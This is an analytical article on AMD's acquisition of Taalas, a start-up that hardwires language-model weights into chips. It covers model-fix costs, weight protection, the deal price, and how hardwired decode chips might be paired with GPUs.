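If a model's weights are faulty, a GPU operator can return to the previous weights or load corrected ones. Correcting a hardwired model requires new masks and new chips, which would take at least two months even on Taalas's schedule. In the example above, replacing 83 cards would cost about $250,000, plus another $2 million in fixed costs.

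An operator could probably reduce some flaws sooner with an adapter or a separate filter, though Taalas hasn't published an example of either. If the flaw is too serious for that, the operator has to switch the chips off. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before it shuts down a generally available model, but reserves the right to move faster for safety or legal reasons. A GPU operator who has to withdraw a model can load another one, but the owner of hardwired chips also loses the use of the hardware.

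Devices in customers' hands would be harder to repair than cards in a data centre, because the manufacturer would have to recall them to change the weights.

### Protecting the weights

A hardwired model can't leak as a file from the chip's rewritable memory, because the original weights are never there. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes this as the most radical way to protect a model from copying, and compares the chips with Intel's, whose intellectual property is partly in the manufacturing process. The alternative is to encrypt the weights and decrypt them only inside a secure part of the processor, as RAND, an American research organisation, recommends in a 2024 security plan. Nvidia's H100 was the first GPU to support this kind of protected computing.

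The comparison with Intel is too favourable. Anyone who steals an HC1 gets all of Llama and the hardware to run it, whereas a stolen GPU contains a model only if the weights are in its memory. The owner of an HC1 also can't delete the weights before selling or discarding the card. This doesn't matter for an open model that anyone can download, but a company that keeps its weights secret would put a copy outside its control with every chip it sold.

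A well-equipped laboratory could presumably remove the chip's layers one by one, photograph the vias and reconstruct the weights. This would be slow and expensive for eight billion cells at this scale, but a rival might still find it cheap compared with training a frontier model. A developer could limit the risk by keeping the chips in its own data centres, but that would rule out embedded devices, where a fixed model otherwise makes the most sense.

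## What did AMD buy, and how might it use it?

AMD bought a company with about two dozen employees, one demonstrated chip and a fast way of adapting that chip to other models. When AMD announced the deal, it promised to combine the technology with its GPUs but didn't explain how. One proposal is for GPUs to process the prompts and hardwired chips to generate the answers. This looks feasible for short conversations, though keeping a busy hardwired chip supplied could take several GPUs.

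### The company

Scott (2026), in *US chip giant AMD to acquire Taalas*, names three founders, all former AMD employees: chief executive Ljubisa Bajic, chief operating officer Lejla Bajic and chief technology officer Drago Ignjatovic. They came to Taalas from senior jobs at Tenstorrent, which also started in Toronto and makes programmable AI processors. Ljubisa Bajic co-founded Tenstorrent and was at various times its chief executive, technology chief and president. Futurum adds that he had worked at Nvidia.

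In 2024, a year after its founding, Taalas announced $50 million from investors including Quiet Capital and Pierre Lamond. It raised another $169 million in February 2026, bringing its total to $219 million over three rounds, according to ServerNews' *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-ускорителей Taalas* (2026).

The team of 24 had spent only about $30 million when it launched the HC1 that same month, which left Taalas with up to $189 million, several times what its first chip had cost. Taalas probably didn't have to sell itself to finish the HC2, but buying wafers in bulk and building multi-chip servers would have cost much more. In AMD's announcement, Bajic cited scale, engineering resources and global reach as the benefits of joining.

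### The price

AMD announced its agreement to buy Taalas on August 6, 2026, without giving a price, and announced on November 17 that the deal had closed. The price was about $2.9 billion in cash and stock, according to the quarterly report AMD filed in November, cited by 박. Up to $1.4 billion of this depends on conditions, so about $1.5 billion is certain. Webrazzi's *AMD, yapay zeka çipi girişimi Taalas'ı yaklaşık 2,9 milyar dolara satın aldı* (2026) gives the same total.

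박 doesn't name the conditions. In deals like this, they are often product milestones, sales targets or a requirement that key employees stay. Product milestones would protect AMD if the HC2 failed. If the payment depends on employees staying, that would suggest AMD cares at least as much about the team as about the chip.

Even the guaranteed part of the price is nearly seven times what investors had put into Taalas. It comes to about $60 million for each of the 24 people who worked on the HC1. That is a lot to pay just to hire them, so AMD presumably also valued the patents and the unfinished HC2.

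SiliconANGLE counts Taalas as AMD's third AI acquisition in nine months, after MK1 and Mext, a start-up that helps computers use memory better. In 2025, AMD also hired the team of Untether AI, another Toronto chip company.

### What AMD has committed to

In August, AMD said it plans to integrate Taalas's technology into its accelerator roadmap and to develop systems that combine it with Instinct GPUs, AMD's line for data centres. The announcement includes the usual legal warning that results may differ.

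AMD's announcement leaves it a lot of freedom in how it uses the technology. AMD doesn't mention the HC1, the HC2 or fixed weights. It writes only that the technology reduces the computing and memory bottlenecks of general-purpose chips. That description could also fit a product with just a small hardwired part.

AMD said only that the technology would complement Helios, its rack-sized AI system, and its ROCm software. SiliconANGLE expects Taalas chips to go inside Helios and developers to program them through ROCm. A hardwired chip needs little programming, so ROCm would probably be used mostly to load adapters and pass work between the chips.

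When the deal closed, Vamsi Boppana, who runs AMD's AI group, said customers need a range of computing products suited to their workloads. In the statement 박 quotes, he named no product, launch date or customer, and AMD named none in August either. XPU.pub thinks some customers may have been interested in Taalas but wanted a large company behind it before they committed. It also thinks a customer's endorsement would help overcome doubts about the approach.

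### Prefill on a GPU, decode on a hardwired chip

XPU.pub suggests that GPUs could handle prefill, which makes good use of their arithmetic units, and leave decode to a Taalas chip, which doesn't have to fetch weights. A request would go through these steps:

1. The GPU runs all the prompt's tokens through the model and stores their keys and values for every layer. It also picks the first token of the answer.
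2. The GPU converts the keys and values to the hardwired chip's number format and sends them, with the first token, over a link such as PCI Express.
3. The hardwired chip writes them into its SRAM. If the model is split across several chips, each receives only the part for its own layers.
4. The hardwired chip generates the rest of the answer, adding new keys and values as it goes.
5. When the user replies, the GPU reads the new message. It needs the keys and values of the previous answer for this, so the hardwired chip has to send them back or the GPU has to compute them again.

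The GPU has its own copy of the weights in HBM, so they never have to move. Nearly all the traffic is the KV cache, which for Llama 3.1 8B takes 64 KB per token at 8 bits per number.

The table below shows what this means for an H200 paired with an HC1. It assumes that the GPU reaches its full 16-bit arithmetic rate and that the link carries 32 GB per second. The last column shows how many GPUs it takes to keep one HC1 busy if it writes 500-token answers nonstop, or 34 of them a second:

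| Prompt | GPU prefill | Cache to move | Transfer | H200s per HC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 16 ms | 66 MB | 2 ms | 0.5 |
| 3,000 tokens | 48 ms | 197 MB | 6 ms | 1.6 |
| 5,000 tokens | 81 ms | 328 MB | 10 ms | 2.7 |

With a 1,000-token prompt, the whole request takes about 47 milliseconds, including 29 milliseconds for the HC1 to write the answer. An H200 working alone would need about 2.2 seconds at the 230 tokens per second that Nvidia measured.

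### What could slow it down

The link is unlikely to be the main problem. The transfer takes only about an eighth as long as the prefill, and the GPU can overlap most of it with the prefill by sending each layer's keys and values while it computes the next layer.

The GPUs themselves are a more likely bottleneck. With 5,000-token prompts, an operator needs nearly three H200s for every HC1. 8-bit arithmetic would roughly halve that number, but the operator would still buy a lot of the HBM that Taalas designed its chip to avoid.

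The HC1's SRAM is another constraint. To start the next request without a pause, the chip has to load one user's cache while it is still generating another user's answer, so it needs room for both. If it has about 490 MB of SRAM, as estimated earlier, each cache can hold at most 3,700 tokens. With longer prompts, the chip would have to finish one answer before loading the next cache. At 5,000 tokens, it would be idle for about a quarter of the time.

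Pairing also doesn't lengthen the context window, even though a GPU would help the HC1 most with long prompts. A GPU can process a 128,000-token prompt, but a single HC1 can't store the resulting cache.

The HC1 may not need a GPU's help with short prompts. It takes 59 milliseconds to process a 1,000-token prompt if it handles one token at a time, compared with 16 for the GPU. But because all the tokens of a prompt are known in advance, the chip may be able to work on different tokens in different layers at once, which could cut its time to about 2 milliseconds. Taalas hasn't published a prefill speed. XPU.pub expects a system that combines GPUs and Taalas chips to be slower than one made only of Taalas chips, but much faster than GPUs alone.

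XPU.pub argues for keeping GPUs in the system mainly because AI labs keep inventing ways to compress the KV cache, and a GPU can adopt them through new software. This only helps if the hardwired chip can read the compressed result. A method that keeps fewer tokens would work because the remaining keys and values stay in the same format, but a method that uses a new number format might not.

The two chips also have to run versions of the model that match closely enough. The HC1's Llama has three-bit and six-bit weights, so a GPU with the original 16-bit weights would produce slightly different keys and values than the HC1 would. This might not make the answers worse, and could even improve them, but Taalas has published no test of it. The safer choice is to give the GPU the same rounded weights, which will be easier with the HC2's standard 4-bit formats. Both chips also need a copy of any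 adapter the customer uses.

### Nvidia and Groq

Nvidia, AMD's main rival, had already made a similar move in December 2025, when it agreed to license Groq's technology in a deal reportedly worth $20 billion, about seven times the price of Taalas. SiliconANGLE reports that Nvidia unveiled a chip based on that technology, the Groq 3, the following March. According to XPU.pub, Nvidia pairs Groq's technology with its GPUs in much the same way as the site proposes for AMD, and AMD may be trying to match this without yet knowing whether customers will accept a hardwired chip in that role.

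Nvidia had a product to show in less than three months because Groq had been building and running its own chips for years. AMD is starting from a demonstration chip, so it will probably need longer.

Groq's chips hold the weights in SRAM, so their owner can load a different model whenever a better one comes out, but each chip holds relatively few weights. With 4-bit weights, DeepSeek R1 would fill about 670 Groq 3 chips, or 2.6 of Nvidia's 256-chip racks, not counting space for users' caches. It would fit on 34 HC2s if that chip reaches its planned capacity.

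A customer who pairs hardwired chips with GPUs takes less risk than one who buys only hardwired chips. When the model goes out of use, the hardwired cards become worthless, but the GPUs can run its successor on their own, though more slowly.

Futurum notes that AMD also has a partnership with Cerebras, which gives it another option for fast answers. Futurum assigns the fastest responses to Cerebras and high-volume work on unchanging models to Taalas. The results for Taalas's HC1 chip don't fit that division very well. The HC1 is far faster than a GPU when each serves a single user, but a fully batched B300 GPU produces more tokens in total.

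### A hardwired block inside a GPU

Futurum suggests AMD could hardwire only part of a GPU for a particular customer. AMD already builds its large GPUs from several smaller chips in one package, so one of these chips could hold a model's weights and share the GPU's HBM with the rest.

The cache would then no longer have to cross a slow link or fit in SRAM, but the hardwired part would have to read it from HBM for every token. At 20 TB/s, roughly what the newest GPUs offer, the chip could match the HC1's 17,000 tokens per second only up to about 9,000 tokens of context with a 16-bit cache. At 128,000 tokens of context, the limit would fall to about 1,200 tokens per second. The same GPU without hardwiring would reach about 600 with 16-bit weights, so hardwiring would only double the speed in very long conversations.

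XPU.pub also suggests combining Taalas's arrays with an FPGA, a type of reconfigurable chip AMD has made since it bought Xilinx in 2022. The FPGA could take over functions that change between versions of a model, or compute the corrections for a fine-tuned version. The HC1's adapters already compute those corrections, so an FPGA would be most useful for the changing functions, though neither the adapters nor an FPGA can replace billions of fixed weights.

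### The design workflow

According to Futurum, the chip matters less to AMD than the workflow behind it, which turns a model into a chip design in weeks. Ten days before the Taalas announcement, the design-software company Synopsys presented AI agents that automate much of ordinary chip design, and AMD was evaluating them. Futurum thinks AMD could combine the workflow with these agents to make custom chips as fast as new models come out. AMD has done some custom work before, designing a version of its MI450-class GPU with Meta.

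Taalas's workflow is fast because the software only has to fill a fixed array with new weights. A customer who wants a different attention circuit, for example, would still have to wait for engineers to design and check it. Futurum writes that Taalas has proved it can deliver silicon in two months, but also lists that figure among the claims that still need validation.

Futurum's other argument is that the founders know AMD's instruction sets, the basic commands its processors carry out, and can therefore decide quickly which parts of a customer's workload to hardwire. They do know how AMD works. But by Futurum's own account, they have spent the past decade on other designs, while AMD introduced the current Instinct family's architecture in 2020. (Futurum wrote the article with the help of AI, and has done business with companies mentioned in it.)

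### Separate cards, or only the team

The simplest option, which XPU.pub also lists, would be for AMD to sell Taalas cards as an alternative to its Instinct GPUs. The cards already fit into ordinary servers, and AMD could offer customers a more dependable supply than a start-up with 24 employees. But AMD would have to find buyers willing to commit to one AI model, and its announcement emphasises systems that include its own GPUs.

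AMD could also drop the technology and move the engineers to other projects. Something similar happened at Untether, which stopped supplying and supporting its chips when its engineers left for AMD. But AMD took on only Untether's team, whereas it bought all of Taalas and told investors that it would put the technology on its roadmap. Abandoning hardwired chips altogether would therefore be a clear change of plan.
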